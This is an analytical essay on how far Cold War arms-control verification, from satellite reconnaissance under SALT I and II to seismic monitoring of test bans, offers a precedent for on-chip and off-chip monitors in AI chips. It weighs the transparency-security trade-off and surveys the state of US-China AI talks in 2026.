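# Satellites and on-chip monitors: how far the arms-control precedent carries over to AI chips

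## Two ways to check a rival, and how they came to be compared for AI chips

Verification is the part of arms control in which a state judges, from the evidence it has gathered, whether another state is keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The monitoring side gathers the evidence, and the monitored side is the state whose activity is checked. In an agreement between two rivals, each is usually both, so a government that asks to see inside the other's installations should expect the same request in return.

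States gather evidence about each other in two ways. The first is to use their own sensors from outside the other state's territory, such as satellites that photograph missile silos or seismometers that detect distant nuclear explosions. Arms controllers call these sensors national technical means. The monitored side supplies no equipment and grants no access. In their 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. The second way is to put people or equipment where the activity takes place, such as inspectors at a missile base or a camera in a uranium plant. This requires the monitored side's consent and gives the monitoring side a foothold at the site.

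Researchers, companies and some officials now discuss similar checks for artificial intelligence, many of them of the second kind. Some proposals involve an on-chip mechanism, a function in an AI chip or its sealed package that reports on how the chip is used or limits that use. Others involve an off-chip monitor, a separate device in the data centre such as a power meter or a tap on a network cable. Advocates often cite the Cold War as proof that hostile states can tolerate such scrutiny. But the monitored side also has reason to worry that a device in its computers could contain a backdoor, meaning hidden access that the owner does not know of or has not agreed to, or a remote disable, a way to stop the chips from a distance.

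### Why the proposals centre on chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of chips work through text, images or other data and correct those numbers a little at a time. A big run can last for months. Using the finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called inference, and it uses much the same chips. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, along with their power supply, cooling and the network that links them.

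Chips are the easiest input to a powerful AI model to count. Anyone can secretly copy code and data and carry them across a border on a small drive. But a training cluster is a physical industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated semiconductor supply chain, as Daley (2026) points out in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy. Negotiators can also set numerical limits on the amount of computation in a training run. Under the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, a coalition led by the US and China would restrict the scale of AI training, with thresholds set in computation, and would check compliance by tracking AI chips.

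Computation is only a proxy for what governments fear. Daley lists three ways around a threshold: a state can hide a cluster, it can split a run among several firms or countries, or its researchers can find more efficient algorithms and train a stronger model within the limit. The first calls for better detection and the second for better accounting, but monitoring can't solve the third, so the parties would have to lower the threshold over time.

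Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. A building full of them might be training a forbidden model or serving chatbots to millions of customers, and the two can look alike from outside. That is the technical reason so many designs put monitors in or beside the chip, and why the choice of precedent matters.

### What each advocate takes from the Cold War

Mauricio Baker of Stanford University says his 2023 paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was the first close study of what nuclear monitoring implies for AI. The paper sorts nuclear agreements into three groups. Non-proliferation treaties require states to declare their nuclear material, which international inspectors then measure and keep under surveillance. Some of the treaties on US and Soviet (later Russian) weapons relied on satellites and presumably spies, while others added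 declarations and on-site inspections. Test bans rely on sensors, including an international network of 300 stations that pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each group, but weaker predecessors did fail. Inspectors whose mandate centred on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. The strongest systems have a good record, but the sample is small. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and the record would not include undiscovered ones.

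For AI, he concludes that if the rules cover training on large numbers of specialised chips, and if states prepare, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those already handled under some nuclear agreement. To prepare, he says, engineers must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing users' data and software, and states must set up an early, incomplete system whose gaps they can close quickly once there is political will. On secrecy, he argues that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so they could presumably accept disclosing the locations of data centres. States have also let foreign inspectors and instruments near sensitive material. He concedes that governments were less willing to pay for verification of AI, which ranked low among their security concerns when he wrote.

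Baker's precedent therefore consists mostly of declarations and inspections, with satellites in a supporting role. That makes it a better match for on-chip mechanisms than the satellite comparison is. But unlike an inspector, who left after measuring a missile, an on-chip mechanism would stay in place as a working part of the machine it monitors.

The difference is even clearer in coverage for a general audience. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), an article in the magazine WIRED, reported on a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to build controls into AI chips. It included a comparison with the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests. Under the CNAS proposal, a government or an international regulator could issue chip licences that need periodic renewal, and could cut off access to AI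 training by refusing to renew them. The comparison holds for the detection part of the scheme, because seismometers made test bans checkable. But it does not extend to the licensing part, which is designed to let a regulator disable training remotely, because seismometers could not stop a test.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026) appeared after prominent figures from the major AI developers had asked the US government, on 28 July 2026, to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that develops verification equipment, so it has a stake in the matter. Its appeal names two models to follow, citing both for their ambition, but they involved different kinds of access. Project Vela, the US research programme on detecting nuclear explosions from afar, is remembered chiefly for its satellites and seismology. In the Joint Verification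 Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists took instruments onto each other's highly secret test sites to measure explosions. Amodo wants to make it possible to check that a set of chips is running only inference, that the model on them is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. These checks need equipment on site, as in the 1988 experiment.

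Other work on AI verification is also optimistic, though more cautiously. The Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many possible AI agreements. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026), who also considers nuclear arms control, argues that new tools could make the rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets.

The most recent contribution is unusual in having both US and Chinese authors, along with others. The Safe AI Forum, which convenes scientists from China and the West on AI risk, released it on 24 November 2026. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from past cooperation about the possibilities and limits of checks between the two countries. They ask how a broad goal of AI governance can become a concrete, checkable claim, and discuss three approaches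 they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. This matters for chips because a monitored country is unlikely to rely on a device that only its rival's engineers have designed and tested. Shih and colleagues do not present any of the mechanisms as ready. They note that some are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research, more testing, and contact with public authorities and industry.

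### The transparency-security trade-off

A state that is complying with an arms-control agreement may still refuse to let its rival check, because access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, introduced this problem as the transparency-security trade-off. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives a simple example. To show that it has not deployed a certain weapon at its bases, a state must reveal where the bases are, which also gives its rival a list of targets.

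An arms-control agreement requires a minimum of transparency, enough for the monitoring side to catch a serious violation. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitored side would reveal so much that it would fare worse in a later war. Agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The minimum rises when a small violation could change the balance of power, as a single secret nuclear weapon might. The maximum falls when the activity being limited takes place close to other secrets. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the states may continue an arms race that both would prefer to avoid.

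Vaynman then asks how the means of monitoring shift these points, and she identifies three factors. The first is how much a state can see without the other's consent. Satellites photograph military bases with or without a treaty, so using the pictures to check a treaty exposes nothing new, and the trade-off does not arise. This is the theoretical basis for the claim that satellites never raised the fears that chips do. It covers only the exposure added by the agreement. Whether the monitored state was content to have satellites overhead in the first place is a historical question.

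Her second factor, demonstrable control, matters most for devices on the monitored side's premises. A tool's makers have control if they can restrict it to what the parties have agreed, for example by fixing its resolution or switching it on only at set times. The control is demonstrable if the monitored side can confirm the restriction. Specialists in nuclear warheads have worked on this problem for years. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as yes or no. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Without such assurance, the monitored side has good reason to suspect that a device collects more than agreed. Vaynman notes that US and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

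The monitored side needs certification, the assurance that such a device reveals and does only what the parties agreed. The monitoring side needs authentication, the assurance that the device and its data are genuine and unaltered. Meeting one need can make the other harder to meet. If the monitored side takes the device away for a private examination, the monitoring side can no longer be sure that it comes back unchanged. If the monitoring side explains exactly how the device works, it may teach its rival how to fool the device.

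The third factor is concealment. When technology makes cheating easier to hide, an agreement needs more transparency, which increases the risk to security. Vaynman applied her scheme to small satellites, drones, additive manufacturing and AI. Her conclusion was mixed but quite pessimistic, because better monitoring tools may also be better tools for espionage. However, she considered AI as a tool for monitoring, and extending the scheme to AI as the thing that states monitor requires a further idea about the technology itself.

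In later work, which Daley summarises, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at how distinguishable a technology is (how easily an outsider can tell its forbidden uses from its permitted ones) and how integrated it is with ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold many commercial secrets unrelated to war. Daley places AI chips between the two. A big cluster is as conspicuous as a silo field but, like a fermenter, it may serve many purposes, including permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and an outsider would struggle to classify its work without learning a good deal more besides.

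### Daley's loop

Daley thinks AI makes the trade-off worse because the familiar problems of verification aggravate one another. He uses a deliberately demanding example, a US-Chinese agreement that requires each country to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. The chips might supply attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about a chip's identity or the software it runs.

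Suppose the monitoring side asks for more assurance and receives data on utilisation, network traffic and the links between chips. It also learns how fast the other country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The monitored side responds by sharing less, and some uncertainty returns. Meanwhile, better AI analysis strengthens both detection and guesswork. An analyst might reconstruct the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of bare attestations, or judge from outages how reliable a country's computing base is. The monitoring side can also store the data until a stronger system can extract more from it. Domestic opponents of the agreement then point to the remaining uncertainty and call for still more assurance, and the cycle repeats.

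He illustrates the political part with the test-ban negotiations of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each government chose its figure according to how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's advice. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the category that would have required intrusive inspection.

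Daley's remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. It should be technically possible to separate the compliance claim from everything else, and the monitored side should be able to verify what the other side has collected, kept and disclosed. He says it is still conjecture that monitoring of AI chips can achieve this against a determined state.

Baker's optimism depends on much the same unproven technology, so he and Daley differ less than their tones suggest. They disagree about what happens once a good method exists. Baker thinks privacy-preserving inspection would largely settle the secrecy problem, while Daley argues that even honest, narrow answers reveal information when a capable machine can combine thousands of them. How much this matters depends on how detailed the reporting is. A yearly total for a whole country would probably give little away, while hourly figures from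 a single laboratory could reveal its schedule. But a yearly total would also be a poor way to catch a training run in time, which is the problem Daley raises. He assumes, without claiming to have shown, that both governments want such a bargain, and adds that a state which expects a lasting monopoly from winning the race would have little reason to join.

### The state of US-China talks in December 2026

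US-China talks have not yet reached these difficulties. The current dialogue dates from the Beijing summit of May 2026. After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and on further talks in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

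Bessent said that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the meeting contained this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi had said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance.

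*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reported that the next session of the dialogue would be held on 27 November, but no press account of the session appears to have followed. In December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. The two governments have announced no arrangement for verifying any limit on AI.

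An arms control treaty for AI does not seem close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said one was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. In August the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, but this remains only a recommendation. On the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

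### Five questions for any monitoring device

Cai's condition is about who controls the arrangement, and the same concern applies to the hardware. Five questions show how closely a device resembles a satellite, whether it is a seismic station, a camera in a nuclear plant or a function inside a chip.

1. Whose equipment is it? A reconnaissance satellite belongs to the state that uses it. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre belongs to its buyer, although an American company designed it, and a monitoring function inside would work for somebody other than the owner.
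2. Where does it sit? It may be in orbit, beyond the border, in a sealed box on the monitored side's soil, on a cable beside the chips or within the chip package. As a rule, a device that is closer to the activity can prove more and expose more.
3. Who can inspect it? Nobody has to open a satellite for its target, because it touches nothing that the target owns. A device on the premises has to satisfy both sides, one seeking certification and the other authentication.
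4. What else could it learn or do? A camera may record more than the parties agreed. A device that is part of a computer, or connected to one, might also carry a backdoor or a remote disable.
5. Can the monitored side remove it? A host can disconnect a sealed station, and the silence will tell the monitoring side that something has happened. A function in the silicon stays for as long as the owner keeps using the chip, which protects the monitoring side against tampering and leaves the monitored side without an exit if relations break down.

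## Satellites and the 1972 arms agreements

Judged by those five questions, a reconnaissance satellite is about the easiest monitor for a rival to accept. The Soviet Union still spent years trying to make such satellites unlawful, and the agreements that protected them came twelve years after the first successful American satellite.

### How the superpowers came to tolerate satellites

In the late 1950s the United States photographed the Soviet Union from the U-2, a high-altitude aircraft. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down, and Washington ended its flights over Soviet territory. Three months later CORONA, a satellite programme that the CIA ran behind a scientific cover story, completed its first successful mission. According to Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007), the one-day mission produced more imagery of the Soviet Union than four years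 of U-2 flights.

The aircraft and the satellite did the same job, but Soviet leaders at first seemed to see a difference. At talks in Paris that May, Nikita Khrushchev demanded an apology for the U-2. Charles de Gaulle told him that "a ton of Russian iron" probably crossed French space every day, and that he had no idea what was in it. Khrushchev replied that craft without a man in them did not bother him, and President Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes, as War on the Rocks recounts. But Khrushchev said this during a quarrel, before any satellite had photographed his country, and Soviet diplomats soon took the opposite position.

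In 1962 the Soviet Union put a draft of basic principles for space before the United Nations. One paragraph declared that collecting intelligence on foreign states by satellite was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". *Warning On Military Uses Of Outer Space*, a 1962 report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, described this paragraph as the main stumbling block in the Soviet text. In 1963 the Soviet delegation went further and proposed that a state should not have to return a spacecraft that came down on its territory with intelligence equipment on board. According to the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, the Americans worded their own UN proposals so as not to affect their reconnaissance satellites.

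Soviet lawyers needed a theory that made Sputnik lawful and "space espionage" unlawful, according to a legal paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American spy satellites. If a state owned the space above its territory without limit, then Sputnik, the first satellite, had violated the sovereignty of every country it passed over in 1957. The Soviet Union was also building its own photographic satellites, the Zenit series. In July 1963 the head of the CIA told the Secretary of State that his agency had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite pictures, as Aftergood (2015) reports in *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images*. That December the General Assembly unanimously passed a compromise declaration on space without the Soviet paragraph on espionage. The dates suggest that Moscow by then had its own spy satellites to protect, though they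 do not prove that this was why it accepted the compromise.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. Colonel F. Ned Hand, an Air Force lawyer on the US delegation, described what followed in a report to his superiors, *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (Hand, 1965). The Soviet bloc had given up the explicit ban but still held that spying from space was illegal, now relying on general phrases in the declaration, such as the duty to act in accordance with international law. At the 1965 meeting, a Hungarian delegate argued that astronauts on a non-peaceful mission were merely soldiers or spies, and a Soviet delegate asked whether his country would have to hand back a bomb on a silver platter. Hand thought there was a real danger that the bloc, the neutral countries and the new nations would together pass a resolution against observation satellites.

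Acceptance therefore came slowly, helped by American silence about the satellites. American officials feared that if they acknowledged the satellites, Soviet leaders would go beyond protesting and interfere with them. An intelligence estimate of August 1960 had concluded that an acknowledgement would compel the Soviet government to react. The US government kept the existence of its satellite reconnaissance classified until 1978, six years after it signed agreements that depended on it.

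### Three promises in the same words

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The first, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), is usually called the ABM Treaty. It restricted defences against long-range missiles to two areas per country, with at most 100 interceptor launchers per area. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The second, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), was to last five years. It barred both countries from building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped missile submarines and their launchers.

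Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three paragraphs, apart from the name of the agreement.

The first paragraph requires each party to use "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check that the other is complying. The negotiators left the term undefined, and the word "satellite" does not appear in the articles of either agreement. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls the phrase a euphemism for each country's technical intelligence systems, which relied chiefly on satellites but also included sensors on the ground and in the air. Each side could therefore choose its own sensors without describing them to the other.

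The same paragraph requires the parties to use these means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". A U-2 flight over Siberia would fail that test, because a state controls its own airspace. In the 1960s, Soviet bloc delegates had cited international law as a reason to treat reconnaissance from orbit as illegitimate. But the Soviet government knew that the technical means were mainly satellites, so by signing the article it in effect accepted that satellite reconnaissance could be lawful.

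In the second paragraph each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means. The treaty does not list forbidden acts, but shooting down, blinding or jamming a satellite would clearly break the promise. The promise protects only equipment that operates lawfully under the first paragraph. The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up under the ABM Treaty, was responsible for questions of "unintended interference". The promise mattered because the Soviet Union had already tested a spacecraft designed to destroy satellites.

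The third paragraph forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means. It is the most demanding of the three, because it restricts what the monitored side does on its own territory. But it did not require either side to change its current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The US delegation was uneasy about this. On 20 May 1972 it made a unilateral statement, which the Soviet side did not sign, that it attached importance to applying Article V to the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

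Much of this had already taken shape informally. By the end of the third round of talks, in Helsinki in December 1970, the delegations had reached an implied understanding about non-interference and about concealment that departed from established building practices. American notes from the time record a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability".

Each government gave up the right to attack or jam the other's sensors, or to invent new ways of hiding the weapons that the agreements limited. The Soviet Union also gave up what was left of its campaign against satellite reconnaissance, at least for treaty monitoring. The United States had to trust that its satellites could verify compliance without inspectors. According to a State Department account, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other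 side's territory. Neither side let in foreign officials or installed foreign instruments to monitor compliance.

In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a different arrangement, an openly acknowledged satellite used only to check treaty compliance. Neither country would have had to disclose anything about its secret satellites, and Washington could have cited the open one when it challenged a violation. The US government rejected the idea. Paine's satellite would have been much closer than the secret ones to the devices that engineers now propose for AI, which also serve one agreed purpose and are open to examination by both sides. The superpowers instead chose to protect the spying equipment they already had, and the American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev later credited the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent.

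### Why the bargain was cheap, and how far each reason holds

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union asked the other's consent before putting a camera into orbit, but a legal right to fly there depended on other states. The United States obtained that right in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 by accepting a package of obligations, including liability for damage caused by its space objects, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. Each side also depended on the other's restraint, because a rival with suitable weapons could have attacked its satellites. Neither could count on its satellites for a five-year agreement without some assurance that they would survive.

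A satellite had no contact with what it photographed, so neither certification nor authentication was a problem. This reason holds up best. Satellites still revealed a great deal. CORONA covered large areas and located installations, and GAMBIT, a companion satellite with a sharper camera, took close-up pictures from which analysts estimated a missile's range or a bomber's load. Nothing was filtered, so satellites would completely fail the standard Daley sets for AI monitoring. Both governments tolerated them because, as Vaynman's argument implies, the pictures would have existed without the treaty.

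A camera in orbit also could not disable a silo. It had no connection to the missile or its controls, so the monitored side would still have a working weapon if relations collapsed. But a country could not be sure that the object overhead was only a camera. De Gaulle had raised this doubt with Khrushchev, and the Soviet delegate who spoke in 1965 of returning a bomb was raising it too. States dealt with that fear through separate bans on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which the superpowers repeated in their 1979 treaty. The suspected hidden function was a weapon in space rather than a way into the monitored side's own equipment.

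The last reason is that satellites served both sides. Scientific American's *Reconnaissance and Arms Control* (1973) described them as the chief means by which both countries checked compliance with SALT I. The United States probably learned more from them, because it published a great deal about its forces that the Soviet Union kept secret about its own. But each side had satellites it wished to keep, and each could retaliate if the other interfered. Of the four reasons, this one best explains the change in Soviet behaviour, because satellites were just as remote and harmless to silos in 1962, when Moscow wanted to ban them.

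Monitoring by satellite was politically easy but expensive. NRO planners expected to fly four missions a year of HEXAGON, a large search satellite then in development, and four of GAMBIT. In the worst case, monitoring an agreement would require six of each, adding $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. Arms control also helped justify the agency's budget. The Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON in the spring of 1969, then reversed itself after officials pointed out that the American negotiating proposals relied on HEXAGON's pictures being available.

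### What the cameras could not count

The Interim Agreement limited weapons that satellites could photograph. A silo is a large fixed hole with a heavy lid, and a missile submarine has to come into port. A protocol to the agreement allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Neither side could enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent when modernising it. In 1968 an American intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because the analysts believed that CORONA satellites would have shown them.

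Mobile weapons were harder to monitor by satellite. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles but dropped the demand to conclude the agreement. It said only that it would regard deploying such launchers as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The greatest gap in satellite monitoring was the number of warheads inside each missile. A photograph of a closed silo shows one launcher whether the missile in it carries one warhead or ten. By 1970 the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could fly to separate targets (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs), and American intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union was developing them too. The Interim Agreement capped launchers but not warheads.

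US officials had considered a ban on testing such missiles, which would have stopped the technology before anyone needed to count warheads. One obstacle was the satellites themselves. A missile of this kind releases several objects in space, and so did the American reconnaissance satellites, which sent their film back in capsules. GAMBIT and CORONA each carried two capsules, and HEXAGON would carry four. In October 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reviewed the features an observer could measure, including the time and place of release, weight, propulsion and atmospheric drag. He concluded that none of them distinguished film capsules from warheads clearly enough to define a ban that either side could verify.

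The people who ran the satellites knew the systems' weaknesses better than the diplomats did. One NRO officer wrote during the talks that the agency's representative needed to "temper the optimism" about what its systems could do. Disputes soon followed. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the agreements, reports allegations that the Soviet Union had stretched, and possibly broken, the terms of SALT I. In one case American satellites found what looked like new silos, but the two governments still had to discuss what the construction was for, and Moscow explained that the structures were launch control facilities.

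### SALT II and hardware made to be seen

The next round of talks tried to limit the weapons that satellites could not easily tell apart. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It repeated the three paragraphs of 1972 and set a ceiling of 1,200 on launchers of land-based, submarine and air-launched ballistic missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate never approved it, so it never formally came into force, although both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits. Its detailed provisions are good evidence of what two hostile states would agree to show each other, but weaker evidence of how well the measures worked.

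The negotiators counted warheads indirectly, using evidence that observers could check from outside. If any launcher of a given type had ever held or fired a missile with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. The maximum number of warheads for each missile was based on its flight tests, which the other side could watch. The Soviet RS-20 had flown with as many as ten, so ten became its maximum. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven but carried three in service, and Washington stated that it would neither test nor deploy the missile with more than three. All the intercontinental launchers around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk counted toward the multiple-warhead total, because missiles with one warhead and with several stood in similar silos there. The rules deliberately overcounted, so ambiguous launchers used up part of the monitored side's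 allowance.

Bombers posed a different problem, because the same airframe could carry bombs or do some other job. The parties agreed to rely on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a heavy bomber type, as tankers. The treaty gave it six months to add features showing that they could no longer serve as heavy bombers, and the United States had to be able to confirm these features by national technical means. Existing heavy bombers without long-range cruise missiles needed only an external difference from the bombers that carried them, even if it had no bearing on what the aircraft could do.

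New or substantially altered launchers, and the submarines that carried them, also had to look different from the outside depending on whether their missiles had multiple warheads. As in 1972, programmes already under way were exempt.

The treaty went furthest on test signals. During a flight test, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to its engineers. American ground stations near the Soviet border, ships, and aircraft intercepted these signals to estimate a missile's characteristics. Under SALT II, each party could encrypt its telemetry unless this would impede verification of the treaty. The requirement was new because each side had to leave part of its engineering data readable by an enemy. It was also hard to apply, because only the testing side knew what an encrypted channel contained, and the monitoring side could reveal how much it was able to intercept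 if it explained which measurements it needed.

SALT II also banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification. The parties were to maintain an agreed database of their strategic weapons and update it at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission. They would also notify each other of certain missile launches in advance. Analysts could now compare the weapons a state declared with those visible in satellite photographs.

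These terms go well beyond outside observation. The monitored side had to redesign equipment, expose data it could have hidden and report its own numbers. But Soviet mechanics would have modified the Soviet tankers with Soviet parts, and no American device would have gone aboard. The closest equivalent for AI would be a state that designed its own data centres so that outsiders could tell training from other work, which would also make satellite images of the buildings more useful.

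Even with these concessions, neither side could establish under SALT II how many warheads a particular missile carried on a given day. The figure of ten for the RS-20 was the most the missile had carried in tests, and the treaty gave neither side the right to open the other's silos and count.

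## Seismic stations, from distant listening to sealed boxes on the other side's soil

Satellites could photograph a nuclear test site but could not show what had exploded beneath it. Governments used seismometers, which record ground movement, to find that out. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union worked well for large explosions and less well for small ones, so from 1958 the United States and Britain asked to put equipment and people on Soviet soil. They and the Soviet Union then bargained for three decades over authentication and certification, the two assurances that monitors in data centres would also have to provide.

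### What a distant seismometer can tell

An underground explosion pushes outwards on the rock, and the push travels through the Earth as waves. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the body that then advised the US Congress on technology, modern instruments are sensitive enough to pick up remarkably small motions. The limit comes from background noise, because wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic also shake the ground. Seismologists reduce the noise by combining the records of several instruments set close together, an arrangement they call an array. In July 1985 an array in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13.)

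Detecting a shock is easier than identifying its cause. Analysts first look at its location and depth. More than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union had to be earthquakes, because they were too deep for a drilled hole or in an implausible place. For the rest, analysts look at the shape of the signal. A bomb presses evenly on the walls of the cavity it creates, so it sends compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock, about equally in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other and produce shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. No single test is fully reliable, so analysts combine them.

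The task gets harder as the explosion gets smaller, partly because small earthquakes are so common. In March 1962, American and British experts estimated that Western instruments could detect Soviet events down to about magnitude 4.75, or some 125 shallow shocks a year (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, 1962). The more sensitive network under discussion at Geneva would reach magnitude 3.75 and detect about 1,000, giving analysts about eight times as many shocks to explain.

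Quarry blasts also complicate detection, because they are explosions too. Mining engineers usually fire a large charge as a rapid series of smaller ones, about a fifth of a second apart, and this can leave a recognisable pattern. But a blast without the pattern isn't necessarily nuclear.

A cheating state can also weaken the seismic signal by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. This can make the signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies, but only 7 to 10 times weaker at high ones. The state might instead wait for an earthquake and test while the earthquake's waves hide the explosion. In one recording from Norway, earthquake waves hid the signal from a half-kiloton Soviet test, which arrived about a minute after them, but the signal became visible when analysts kept only the higher frequencies. High frequencies therefore help catch evasion, but stations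 outside the Soviet Union could not always detect them from a small explosion.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that distant stations and other national technical means could reliably monitor tests above ten kilotons. Most experts thought a limit of around five kilotons was workable with a good network inside the Soviet Union and strict rules on industrial blasting. Below one or two kilotons, even an extensive internal network might detect a muffled test without being able to identify it. A complete ban covers tests of every size, including small explosions that the governments seeking one could not monitor from abroad.

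Specialists continued to disagree about how serious this was. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (*Scientific American*, 1982) argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even against strenuous evasion. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from Livermore in *Science*, found that a ban needed extensive networks inside the country and that even those could not guarantee that every test would be identified. Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, had an interest in continued testing, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which had no such interest, agreed with it about the smallest explosions. The disagreement was mostly over how much a few undetected small tests would matter, which is a political question.

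### From 170 control posts to a box without men

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They recommended 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they agreed that this system would identify at least 90 percent of five-kiloton events and locate them to within about five miles, while one-kiloton events would need unusually good conditions. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that the scientists left open who would staff the posts and who would decide on an inspection.

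Both governments saw these as questions about intelligence. President Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers". The Soviet delegation wanted host-country staff at the posts and, for a time, what amounted to a veto over inspections. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the clash in general terms: Washington thought a promise to disarm was worthless without control, while Moscow thought control without disarmament amounted to espionage. In November 1961 the Soviet government completely withdrew its earlier acceptance of inspections.

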